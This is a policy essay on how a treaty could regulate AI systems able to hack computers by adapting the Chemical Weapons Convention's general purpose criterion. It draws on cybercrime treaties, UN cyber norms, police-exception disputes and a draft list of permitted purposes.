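A customer who uses a model on a company's servers has permission to use it but doesn't possess it. No one can tell from the account alone whether the customer is a bank's security team or someone trying to rob the bank, so a ban on access would stop both unless it depended on purpose. Another rule in the chemical convention fits better. It forbids states to transfer chemical weapons to anyone or to help anyone make them. A similar rule could cover a company that knowingly sells attack capability to criminals, without requiring the account to be classified as a weapon.

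Finally, the ban could cover a model's outputs. No one can reliably tell from a finished exploit whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a ban on outputs would soon become a ban on exploits in general. Outputs also include plain-language explanations, and a ban on those would cover security warnings and university courses. Even a software fix can help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

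### Fitting code into the chemical categories

A drafter should treat exploits like toxic chemicals and destructive payloads like munitions, because exploits have many legitimate uses and destructive payloads have few. The chemical convention exempts toxic chemicals held for a permitted purpose, but it makes no such exception for munitions "specifically designed" to release them. This legal comparison reverses the functional one, in which the payload is the poison because it does the harm, and the exploit is the shell that gets it to the target.

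The cyber equivalent of precursors, the ingredients of toxic chemicals, is harder to identify. In their work on AI, Reinhold and Reuter call stockpiled vulnerabilities and exploits the "base material" of cyber weapons. They have a strong example in EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency secretly kept. After it leaked, other attackers used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya malware campaigns, which did enormous damage in 2017.

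A software maker needs to know about a flaw to repair it. If a treaty treated that knowledge as a precursor, every bug report would be a prohibited weapon unless it had a permitted purpose. For an AI system, the precursors would be chips, training data and an ordinary base model, which have a wide range of other uses.

The "specifically designed" test works better. In Biller and Schmitt's example, a rock that a soldier picks up in a fight is not legally a weapon, but a small club made for hitting people is. A model fine-tuned only for attack is like the club, and a general-purpose model is more like the rock.

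A developer might try to escape the test by giving an attack model a harmless second function. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. The protocol addresses this kind of evasion by covering lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The same wording would prevent an army from passing off an attack model as a coding assistant. Without the word "combat", it would also cover a model that a security company had trained to attack its clients' networks with their permission.

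The convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility covers equipment designed, built or used for that purpose since 1946, with an exemption for very small plants. The word "used" is a problem for AI. Requiring a state to destroy or convert a plant that has made sarin is reasonable, but the same rule would cover a general-purpose model that once wrote ransomware for a criminal, even if it had also written harmless software for millions of other people.

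### Whether a general-purpose model is a chemical or an industry

Several writers treat AI as closer to an industry than to a weapon. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, contrasted AI with landmines and missiles because AI has countless civilian uses. It concluded that states might ban particular military uses but probably not all of them. The National Institute for Public Policy, another think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons. GGI compares a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine, which can power both civil and military aircraft.

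*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likens the infrastructure for AI to chemical precursors and plants that also have civilian uses. If the comparison holds, a treaty should keep the models legal, require monitoring of the most worrying ones, and ban only what people make with them.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because a model with agent software can both write an exploit and carry out the intrusion. The same file serves as factory and weapon, whereas a chemical plant only makes the poison, and someone still has to fill the shells and fire them. A thief who steals model weights also needs only computers to run them, without the construction that stolen plans for a chemical plant would require.

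The industry view is right about what most people do with these models, but it overstates how far civilian use is from attack. A treaty could account for both uses by treating a general-purpose model with proven hacking ability as the chemical convention treats chlorine, an industrial staple that is also toxic. The convention allows chlorine for industry and bans it as a weapon.

### Defining weaponisation by effect

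In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that governments should define the weaponisation of AI by its effects rather than by computing power. They point out that Ukraine's army uses models that run on modest hardware and are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. A threshold set for the largest models does not cover these models.

Gupta and Reddie also think computing thresholds are politically weak. In January 2025 the US government issued export rules based on computing power, and within four months it announced it would withdraw them. In December it approved sales of advanced chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that these changes were easy because nobody had defined the harm the rules were meant to prevent, so the debate could turn to trade.

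Their own definition of weaponisation is the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of AI to do physical, digital or psychological harm, to give one side an "asymmetric advantage" in a conflict, or to make any of these effects much easier to bring about. A system that can generate exploits for unknown flaws qualifies because of what it can do, whatever its developer intended, while a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not. To assess hacking ability, they suggest measuring how often a model produces a working exploit in an isolated environment and how long it takes.

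This definition of a weapon is too broad. Because the word "or" makes capability sufficient without hostile intention, a security company's model would count as weaponised once it worked well. "Asymmetric advantage" could include software that plans an army's deliveries. Including psychological harm would also revive an old dispute. Mulbry describes an agreement among members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which include China and Russia, that counts mass "brainwashing" as information war, and critics see this as an excuse for censorship.

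The definition of capability is much more useful if it describes only the object, as "toxic chemical" does in the chemical convention, and leaves purpose to a separate test. It would need a minimum level, because almost any model that can program can write some simple exploit. The chemical convention sets no minimum toxicity and relies on type and quantity to exclude harmless cases, but there is no obvious way to measure the quantity of a model. A treaty might instead cover AI systems that can complete a realistic intrusion without human help, and let a technical body update the test.

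Systems specifically designed to cause destruction could come under a stricter rule, as chemical munitions do, with an exception only for protective research. The ordinary purpose test would apply to all other capable systems, including those most programmers use.

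## Finding a purpose that states will forbid

Under the criterion, an AI model that can break into computers would be lawful or unlawful depending on its holder's purpose. The criterion only works if some purposes are already unlawful. If every state may lawfully break into its rivals' computers, a general who keeps a model for that purpose commits no violation for an inspector to find.

The delegates who met in Geneva in 1925 tried to ban exports of gas before banning its use. This was difficult because armies could still lawfully fight with gas, so a buyer who wanted it for war had a lawful purpose. Once states had promised not to use gas, a government that filled shells with it had to explain why.

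Many states joined the Geneva Protocol on condition that they could retaliate in kind if an enemy used gas first. Deterrence therefore remained an acceptable reason to keep a stockpile, and several countries kept very large ones for decades. The two later conventions removed that reason by allowing no exception for retaliation. A cyber treaty that banned only the first strike would let states keep offensive cyber units as a deterrent, which is how governments commonly describe them.

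The condemnation of poison is older than the Protocol. Brown and Friedman, in *A Cyber Warfare Convention?*, trace it to the Union Army's field manual of 1863, which ruled out poison in any form, and to the Hague agreements of 1899 and 1907. They also note that these rules did nothing to prevent the gas attacks of the First World War, which killed more than 100,000 people. So a ban on use can fail badly in its first war and still help later drafters, because it gives them a purpose that no government will openly defend. In cyber operations, there are purposes that are similarly condemned when private people pursue them, but very few that are condemned when states do.

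### Private intruders

Most countries already criminalize breaking into a computer without permission. The main treaty on the subject is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in November 2001 and which took effect in July 2004. According to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, the convention lists crimes that each member state must put into its own law. About 80 states have joined, though Russia, China and India have not.

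Its basic offence is intentional access to a computer system "without right". This suits a purpose test well because the offence depends on whether the owner gave permission and applies whatever the intruder uses, whether an AI agent or a guessed password.

Article 6 of the convention also covers tools, making it a crime to produce, sell or obtain a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing the treaty's main computer offences, if the person intends someone to use it that way. It expressly exempts authorised testing. Of the rules now in force for software, this is probably the closest to the general purpose criterion, because it combines a type of object, a forbidden purpose and a protected purpose.

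Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime differs from the general purpose criterion in two ways that matter for AI. It covers only tools designed or adapted "primarily" to commit offences, which would exclude a general-purpose model whose developer mainly wants to sell a coding assistant. It also requires the prosecutor to prove criminal intent, whereas the chemical convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. States can also opt out of most of Article 6.

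The United Nations has since produced a second treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, with a similar set of core offences. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and 71 states and the European Union signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the United Nations. Russia, which had proposed the treaty, signed it, as did China. The United States did not sign, and its State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing the text.

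Few of the signatories have ratified the treaty. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a Dutch government record, shows that Azerbaijan ratified it in April 2026. Viet Nam was the third state to ratify, according to Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The treaty needs 40 parties to take effect. UNODC, the UN office responsible for it, gives 31 December 2026 as the last day for signing, but states can still join after that date without having signed.

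For private actors, a treaty on AI capability could define the forbidden purpose as access to a computer system without the owner's permission. Governments on both sides of most disputes have already accepted that wording, so a drafter would not have to persuade anyone that the purpose is wrong. Enforcement is the weak point, since a government that finds its local criminals useful may not prosecute them.

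The same formula does not work for governments. An intelligence officer who hacks a foreign ministry usually has legal authority from their own country. The hack is a crime under the victim country's law, but neither cybercrime treaty requires states to give up such operations.

### What states allow themselves

International law has no general ban on espionage or military cyber operations. States prosecute the spies they catch but also employ their own, and by 2015 at least 29 governments had units for military cyber operations.

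Rules that predate cyber operations already forbid some of them. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force against another state, and the laws of war prohibit attacks directed at civilians, so a state that opened a dam by computer to drown a town would break the law just as if it had bombed the dam. It is harder to say which milder operations are unlawful. Dahinden (2022), in *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace?*, describes broad agreement that international law applies in cyberspace but no agreement on how to apply it, including on what counts as an armed attack.

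In 2015 a UN group of government experts tried to fill part of this gap with 11 norms of responsible state behaviour. Under several of them, states should help others, for example by reporting software vulnerabilities and responding to other states' requests for assistance. States should also try to stop the spread of malicious tools, and should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations.

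Under the norm that looks most like a forbidden purpose, a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water services, or impair its service to the public. But the norm covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government can accept it and still argue that its own operation was lawful. Another norm, against harming the official teams that respond to computer emergencies, is narrow but has no such qualification. It shows that states can agree to put a target off limits altogether.

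None of the norms is binding, and Pleil (2024) writes in *Don't sanction cyberweapons — sanction how they're used* that states violate them frequently. Pleil wants to make the norms more binding and to use attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack, to hold governments to account.

The most recent UN working group, open to all member states, ended in July 2025 with a report that every government accepted. The states agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to continue the discussion from 2026, but they did not turn the norms into law. The forum can consider new binding rules, but it decides by consensus. Russia still wants a new treaty, while the United States and most European governments would rather work out how existing law applies.

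Pairs of states have sometimes gone further. In 2015 Russia and China signed a pact that included a promise not to hack each other, according to Just Security. The same year, the United States and China promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets to give their own companies a commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop spying on each other, so whether copying a file broke the promise depended on why it was copied.

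Two rival powers thus accepted a true purpose test. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions into American firms in the year after the agreement, although the decline had begun before it. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The case suggests that states can agree to forbid a purpose while keeping the technique, but that such a promise may not last long without a way to settle accusations.

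### Giving up weapons that work

People who wanted a cyber treaty looked to the chemical convention well before AI models could hack. Geers's *Cyber Weapons Convention* (2010) proposed it as a useful model, noting that 98% of the world's governments had ratified it and that chemical weapons had almost completely lost their legitimacy. Geers also thought fear of terrorist cyber attacks was strong enough to build a political consensus. But gas had been losing its legitimacy since long before the convention, and a cyber treaty with the same text would not have that history behind it.

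Brown and Friedman have a less encouraging explanation of why states gave up chemical and biological weapons. Using data on which states possessed these weapons between 1945 and 2000, they found that several abandoned them without a treaty requiring it. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, for example, and Britain and France dropped theirs after acquiring nuclear weapons.

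States were willing to give up chemical and biological weapons for partly moral but largely practical reasons. Gas and germs are expensive to store safely. Wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict, and some agents can spread back to the side that released them. These weapons are also a poor deterrent against a country with nuclear weapons. Brown and Friedman conclude that states' belief that the weapons were of limited use mattered more than whether anyone could verify the ban.

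Cyber weapons do badly by this measure. They are cheap, they already serve a wide range of military and intelligence aims, and programmers keep extending what they can do. Brown and Friedman also doubt that revulsion will help bring about a ban, because cyber weapons "generally leave no images at all". They suggest that a state can reduce the risk of its own cyber weapons harming it by having its attackers tell its defenders which flaws to repair, a precaution with no easy equivalent for germs.

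By their own evidence, however, possession fell most steeply immediately after the two conventions opened for signature, and they accept that the treaties probably played some role. Later events also weaken the argument about control. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread around the world, crippling the shipping company Maersk and reaching firms in Russia itself. Microsoft had published a fix for the main Windows flaw it exploited three months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

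Cyber attacks can also kill, even if the deaths are not filmed. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death. Neither the attack nor the death led any major power to renounce its own cyber operations, so Brown and Friedman's main point holds.

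AI strengthens that point by making offensive operations more useful to the states that already conduct them, but weakens it by putting similar abilities within reach of small states and criminals. A cheap weapon is worth less to a strong country once everyone has it. Meselson made this argument about germ weapons to the Nixon administration, warning that they could let weaker countries kill on a mass scale, an ability the United States had no interest in spreading. American and Chinese officials might come to see automated hacking the same way, though there is little sign of it yet.

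### Banning conduct instead of possession

Supporters of a cyberwar convention answer the sceptics differently, arguing that states could keep their cyber weapons. The treaty would ban certain conduct, such as striking first or attacking civilian targets, but not development or possession, because it is so hard to define a cyber weapon before someone uses it.

This also means that states would have to verify only who carried out an attack, not who holds which tools. Investigators have become much better at identifying attackers. The supporters propose a joint body to do this, modelled on the monitoring system for the treaty banning nuclear tests. That system, which is planned to have 337 facilities worldwide, supplies data that most states could not collect alone.

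Some critics object that technology changes too quickly for a treaty. Supporters reply that rules about conduct go out of date slowly, as the laws protecting civilians in war have. Other critics think it is too early for a treaty, because states rarely restrict a weapon before they have learned what it can do for them. Supporters cite as a counterexample the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had put them there.

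The replies about speed and timing are convincing. The comparison with nuclear tests is less convincing, because a seismometer detects a large underground explosion whether or not the tester cooperates, whereas tracing an intrusion often depends on secret intelligence that governments are reluctant to give an international body. A convention of this kind would also ban only use, as the Geneva Protocol did. Drafters of a later treaty could adopt the purpose it forbids, but they would still have to write the rule on possession.

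For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) interviewed 10 specialists from Germany, the United States and Switzerland, and asked whether a cyber agreement could focus on purpose, as the chemical convention's general purpose criterion does. One answer was that there seemed to be no other way to write prohibitions for cyberspace, although purpose is "always very difficult to determine". Another was that the criterion cannot work unless investigators can find out who was behind an attack.

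The chemical convention bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. Another answer overlooked this ban on possession. It described the convention as regulating how people use an instrument, not the instrument itself, and recommended the same approach for cyber weapons. The worry about identifying the attacker also applies mainly to bans on use, because an inspector who finds a stockpile of sarin usually knows whose it is.

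The full study, a chapter of *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023), found that the experts raised the lack of political will and the lack of definitions much more often than other obstacles. States are still discovering what cyber tools can do for them, and they fear that rivals would cheat. Reinhold and colleagues concluded that an agreement should ban certain actions instead of technologies and would need a credible way to attribute attacks.

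Ten interviews cannot establish what experts in general believe. All the interviewees came from the Global North, few had a technical background, and some had written parts of the literature to which the study compared their answers. The interviews took place in December 2021 and January 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The emphasis on political will is still plausible, since the UN talks have produced so little.

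One interviewee thought that a cyber attack with massive effects on civilians might convince the wider public that such attacks are morally unacceptable. Something like this happened with gas after the First World War. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* raises the fear that governments will not talk seriously until an attack has cost hundreds of thousands of lives.

### Hospitals, power grids and banks

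States that will not renounce all cyber attacks might still renounce attacks on particular targets. Project Syndicate's *Can Cyberwarfare Be Regulated?* says it is possible to limit attacks on some civilian targets, even though the same program can be legitimate or malicious depending on its user's intent. One expert whom Reinhold and colleagues interviewed also thought the states with these capabilities could realistically agree on which targets are acceptable.

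Attacking hospitals is the easiest purpose to get states to forbid. The laws of war already protect hospitals, attacking them brings little military advantage, and no government would defend doing so in public. A treaty could extend that protection to peacetime. But it would need to cover recklessness as well as purpose. The WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England in 2017, although the attackers had not singled out hospitals.

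States would find it much harder to agree to forbid attacks on power grids, because armies use electricity too and military planners often regard a grid as a lawful target in war. States also prepare for such attacks long in advance. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to energy, water and transport networks in the United States, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. A ban on attacking the grid would not cover this hidden access, but a rule modelled on the conventions' ban on possession could treat the access itself as a violation.

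The best argument for banning attacks on financial systems is self-interest. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on counterterrorism and cyber security quoted by Brown and Friedman, expected most countries to sign a treaty against attacking each other's banking networks, since otherwise "the entire international banking system could go down". That reasoning does not apply to a country with little stake in the system, such as North Korea, whose hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Intelligence services also want to keep reading payment records to follow money, so states would be more likely to accept a ban on altering, destroying or stealing funds and records if it still let them read the records.

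Narrow bans like these are probably achievable, but under them the criterion would rule out few AI hacking systems. If attacks on hospitals are the only forbidden purpose, attacks on any other target are permitted, so an army could keep any system it liked by saying it was for use against enemy radar. The type and quantity of its systems would seldom disprove this, because hospitals and military headquarters run much of the same software. The chemical convention avoids this problem by forbidding the use of poison as a method of warfare against anyone, including soldiers.

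Forbidding a narrow purpose would matter most for tools that fit only one kind of target. In 2017, for example, attackers used malware called Triton against safety controllers meant to prevent explosions and toxic gas leaks at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. An AI system trained mainly to defeat such controllers would be hard to explain except as preparation for an attack or research into preventing one.

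To reach general-purpose models, the criterion would have to forbid a broader purpose. The broadest that major powers might accept is perhaps disabling or destroying civilian systems, in peace or war. This would cover hospitals, banks and most power grids, but leave espionage and attacks on armed forces lawful. A military that held such a system could still claim it was for one of the lawful uses, so the treaty would have to require evidence that the system fitted that use.

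### Government proposals on AI in late 2026

Current diplomacy on AI is mostly not about forbidding particular purposes. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

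It is still a proposal, and none of those headings forbids a purpose. "Beneficial use" could eventually become a list of permitted purposes, but such a list has legal force only if the treaty also prohibits everything outside it. The headings on disclosure and independent checks would be more immediately useful, because a purpose test works only if outsiders can learn what a developer holds.

China's main recent proposal is a set of draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, which its government published in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). One stated aim is to prevent misuse, but the draft would restrict the export of listed technologies and would not ban any use internationally.

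Human control, which is central to the British proposal, would not give states a purpose to forbid either, because an officer can supervise every step an AI system takes while using it to shut down a city's hospitals.

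## Writing the permitted purposes

Under the criterion, a treaty bans every purpose it does not permit, so the list of permitted purposes determines how much the ban covers. The chemical convention permits four kinds of purpose, and some have been much easier to keep within limits than others.

The exception for industry and other peaceful work is very broad, and anyone can claim it, as Iraq did in the 1980s when it made nerve agents under the name of a pesticide company. The military exception is narrower because it excludes any use in war that depends on toxicity, so it does not permit what the treaty bans. An army may fire white phosphorus to make a smokescreen, although the fumes are harmful, but it may not fire the same shell to poison people.

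The exceptions for police work and for protection have caused more trouble.

### Tear gas for the police

The committee of experts that advised the 1932 disarmament conference on chemical weapons treated police tear gas as a separate problem. Some governments argued that ordinary police weapons could kill or maim, while tear gas caused only passing pain and restored order just as well. In its report to the League of Nations, the committee accepted that this argument had some merit, but warned that a state could prepare for chemical war while claiming to equip its police. It therefore wanted an international commission to compare police stocks with police needs.

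The committee thought these figures might have to stay confidential, so that criminals would not learn what the police had. It had also heard that firms in some countries sold tear gas devices for protecting private property, and it wanted governments to regulate that trade.

The chemical convention permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", so police may use riot control agents, but states promise not to use them as a method of warfare. These agents are chemicals such as tear gas, whose irritating effects disappear soon after exposure ends. The rule was largely a response to the Vietnam War, in which American forces used the tear gas CS to drive enemy soldiers out of bunkers and into gunfire. Each state must declare which riot control agents it holds, but not how much of each, so nobody can make the comparison that the 1932 committee wanted.

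A clear rule has not prevented violations. Ukraine has reported thousands of Russian attacks with riot control agents since 2022, and laboratories working for the OPCW have found one such agent, CS, in samples from the front. Russia denies using it. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* says Russia "repeatedly violates" the convention. Russia can hardly claim the rule is vague, because Russia's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) acknowledges that the convention explicitly prohibits using riot control agents in war.

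### The Moscow theatre siege

In the Chemical Weapons Convention, the exception for police work covers law enforcement "including" riot control. That word implies that some chemicals other than riot control agents are allowed, but the convention does not say which. The drugs that a few countries use for lethal injection would be one example. In October 2002 Russian forces pushed the limits of the exception when they pumped an aerosol containing fentanyl derivatives into a Moscow theater where hostages were being held.

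More than 40 armed Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre on 23 October. They demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya and placed 18 suicide bombers among the hostages. Early on 26 October, security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011). The bombers lost consciousness within minutes. Troops then stormed the building and shot most of them before they woke.

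By the end of 2002 investigators had counted 129 dead hostages: 102 had died at the scene (three from gunshots), 21 on the way to hospital and six in emergency rooms. Other official counts differ because the authorities used different methods and hospital and morgue records were incomplete. *Fentanyl and its derivatives*, a medical review, gives 130 dead and attributes 125 of the deaths to the gas, which is more than one hostage in eight.

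Survivors and relatives told the court that rescuers had laid unconscious people on their backs, that some of them had choked, and that hospitals did not know which drug they were treating. The government replied that it had sent 458 ambulance teams and that its troops had injected an antidote inside the theatre. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the court found the authorities were entitled to use the gas but had planned the rescue so badly that they violated the hostages' right to life.

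That ruling was about human rights, and whether the chemical convention covers the gas is a separate question. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* (Valenzuela-Tapia, Quintul and colleagues, 2025) describes the gas as based on relatives of the painkiller fentanyl. The convention covers such a gas even if the dose is meant only to put people to sleep, because a toxic chemical does not have to be lethal.

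The purpose is easy to defend under the convention, since freeing hostages is plainly police work. It is harder to say whether the type and quantity of gas fitted that purpose. The gas killed an eighth of the hostages, which makes it look like a poor fit, but the bombers might have killed everyone. No member state brought a formal complaint.

### The 2021 decision on aerosols

The member states took 19 years to decide whether police may use such a gas. In *Agent of change* (2012), a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Michael Crowley warned that leaving the question open could let a government hide an offensive programme behind police work. He also noted that nobody had settled where law enforcement ended and warfare began. A year earlier, a panel advising the OPCW had warned that counter-terrorism and low-intensity warfare were becoming hard to tell apart from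 policing.

Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the effort to close the gap, according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021). Under the OPCW's decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), spraying people with chemicals that act mainly on the brain and spinal cord is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision cites the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had found that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. A cloud spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and the chemical has to work fast. The decision does not affect medical or other permitted uses.

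The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. The states in favour made up less than half of the membership. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, which excludes abstentions. If abstentions had counted, it would have failed by one vote. India, Indonesia and South Africa abstained.

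China, Iran, Russia and Syria rejected the decision. They argued in Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021) that it changed states' obligations and was therefore an amendment, which needs a different procedure. They also argued that the general purpose criterion lets each state choose its own methods of law enforcement. Russia had complained earlier that the draft did not list the chemicals it covered, that no treaty defines "law enforcement", and that ordinary tear gas is also an aerosol. After the vote, its envoy told TASS that the decision might affect about 10,000 substances and would have no practical consequences.

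The complaint about the missing list is weak, because the convention has never depended on a list and the decision concerns one way of using these drugs. The objection about tear gas is also weak, because the decision expressly separates riot control agents from the drugs it covers. But Russia was right that "law enforcement" has no definition, and the decision does not supply one. The decision's legal force is doubtful too. *OPCW* (Quinn, 2021), a summary of the conference, quotes the South Korean delegate, who voted in favour, as saying that the decision creates no obligations for states.

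A drafter should define any police exception in the original text, because narrowing it later can take decades and the states that most need restraining may not accept the narrower version.

### Making a threat in order to study it

The exception for protection is difficult because defenders often need the weapon they are defending against. Testing a mask takes very little poison, but the 1932 committee noted that testing shelters and ways to decontaminate ground requires using larger amounts outdoors. It feared that banning this work would give a state that broke the treaty "a decisive superiority".

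The biological convention also permits protective work. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed how far the United States had taken such work. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without a fuse, and tested it to learn how well the design worked. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy, and made harmless bacteria there to see whether terrorists could build and run such a factory unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a genetically altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

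The US government said that all three projects were defensive, though it would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Iraq. The claim is credible for the anthrax, since there was a vaccine to test and the work needed very little of the strain. The bomblet is harder to justify because the convention's ban on means of delivery has no exception for protection, and US officials had disagreed about whether it was lawful. The government had left the projects out of the annual declarations that members make about their biodefence work, and weeks before the report it had rejected a draft protocol that would have introduced inspections.

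If the projects had been declared, other governments could have asked about them earlier, though a declaration would not have proved that they were defensive. Getting states to declare is difficult. Members of the biological convention agreed in 1991 to report their biodefence programmes every year, but for decades fewer than half sent in any report. The chemical convention makes a similar declaration compulsory, yet Alexander Kelle wrote in UNIDIR's *The CWC Review Conference* (2002) that only a minority of members had complied in the treaty's first five years. Openness is also risky, because a full account of a defence programme shows an attacker what the programme cannot stop.

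Limits on quantity work fairly well for chemicals. A member state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, which is ample for testing masks but very little for a war. By comparison, the United States alone had declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The 1932 committee thought governments could get around a limit on their armed forces by passing the experiments to private firms, so a limit should apply to the whole country.

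Weight matters much less for germs, because they multiply, and not at all for an AI model, because its holder can copy it at will. But the defender's problem is the same, since a bank testing whether its network would stop an AI attacker needs an AI attacker of about the same skill. For such tests, a treaty could limit where the system runs, for example to declared sites with no connection to outside networks.

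### A draft list for AI

Suppose a treaty covers AI systems that can complete a realistic intrusion without human help. A closed list might allow someone to hold such a system only for these purposes:

- ordinary computing, such as writing software, that does not involve attacking any system;
- authorised testing, within limits that the owner of each system has set in writing;
- vulnerability research on the researcher's own copies of software, if the researcher reports each flaw to the software's maker by a fixed deadline;
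- defence of the holder's own systems, or of other people's at their request, without entering anyone else's;
- police operations against targets named in a judge's warrant, on the state's own territory or with the other state's consent;
- intelligence gathering by a state agency that only reads and copies data;
- military operations against military targets during an armed conflict.

The permitted purposes have to include ordinary computing, or the treaty would outlaw every capable coding assistant. This exception is as broad as the chemical convention's exception for industry, and an attacker could exploit it in a similar way by describing a model built for cyberattacks as a programming tool.

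### Testers, researchers and defenders

Authorised testing is the strongest candidate for the list, because owners cannot repair weaknesses they do not know about. AI could also make thorough tests affordable for a small hospital. The likely abuse is a false or careless claim of permission. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired two testers to try breaking into its courthouses. A county sheriff arrested them inside one that the county owned, because the county had not agreed to the test. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The same confusion about who can give permission can arise when a company rents computers from a cloud provider, so the draft requires permission from the owner of each system, not just from the client paying for the test.

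Researchers who write an exploit to demonstrate a flaw can also sell it. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone, and finding such a flaw takes the same work whether the researcher sells or reports it. A reporting deadline is a fairly good way to distinguish research meant for reporting from research meant for sale. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

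The report should go to the product's maker, not to a government. Since 2021 China has required companies to tell a ministry about flaws in their products within 48 hours, and Western analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence services benefit from these reports. An AI model may find flaws faster than anyone can fix them, so the deadline should apply to reporting a flaw, not to repairing it.

Defenders will want AI agents that respond as fast as AI attackers do. These agents become dangerous when they pursue an intruder outside the defender's own network. Attackers usually work through other people's computers, so an agent that strikes back may shut down a clinic's server. Governments use the word "defence" even more broadly. In 2018 the US military adopted a policy of "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source, often inside foreign networks. Under the draft this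 would not count as defence, and the United States would have to justify it as intelligence or military work.

The draft would sometimes stop a helpful act, and the wording of its police exception affects which ones. In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted hackers' access tools from hundreds of American computers before telling the owners. The exception would allow this because it covers targets named in a warrant. If it covered only suspects' computers, the draft would have forbidden the operation.

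### Police hacking and the Pall Mall code

Encryption has made ordinary wiretaps much less useful, but police can get around it by hacking the device. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals. Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests by mid-2023.

The abuses are also well known. The Israeli company NSO Group sells its Pegasus spyware to governments for use against terrorists and serious criminals, but researchers have found it on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians. A warrant may restrain police very little. In 2015 the FBI used one warrant from a magistrate in Virginia to search more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries while investigating child abuse images. The draft would require those countries' consent, which would slow such cases and might let some suspects escape.

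An undefined exception for "law enforcement" would be worse in a rule on hacking than it has been in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a government that treats criticism as a crime could call spying on its critics police work. Requiring a judge's warrant would guard against this only where judges can refuse to issue one.

The Pall Mall Process is the main current attempt to define legitimate use of commercial hacking tools. Britain and France launched it in February 2024 to deal with the trade in these tools, and more than 20 states supported its code of practice in April 2025. The code allows governments to use the tools, under four headings: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Under the code, states should keep their use lawful, necessary and proportionate, subject it to independent review, and avoid buying from companies that enable abuse.

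These conditions are sensible, and a drafter could attach most of them to the police exception. But the code contains no closed list of purposes. Its conditions mainly concern how carefully a government hacks, so a state could meet them while spying on almost anyone its own law allows. The code is also voluntary, and Israel was not among its supporters in April 2025.

Its focus on commercial tools leaves a gap that AI will probably widen. An agency with a capable model can write exploits that it would once have had to buy, so rules about buying would miss much of its hacking. A treaty should apply the same conditions whether an agency bought its tools or made them.

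### Intelligence and military operations

Governments would insist on an exception for intelligence. They use hacking to learn of attacks in advance and to check whether other states keep their promises, and few would join a treaty that banned this. But access that lets someone read a network usually also lets them damage it. In a campaign discovered in 2020, Russian spies hid a backdoor in a software update from SolarWinds, which about 18,000 organisations installed. The spies stole data from only a small fraction of them, but they could have used the same access to wipe disks.

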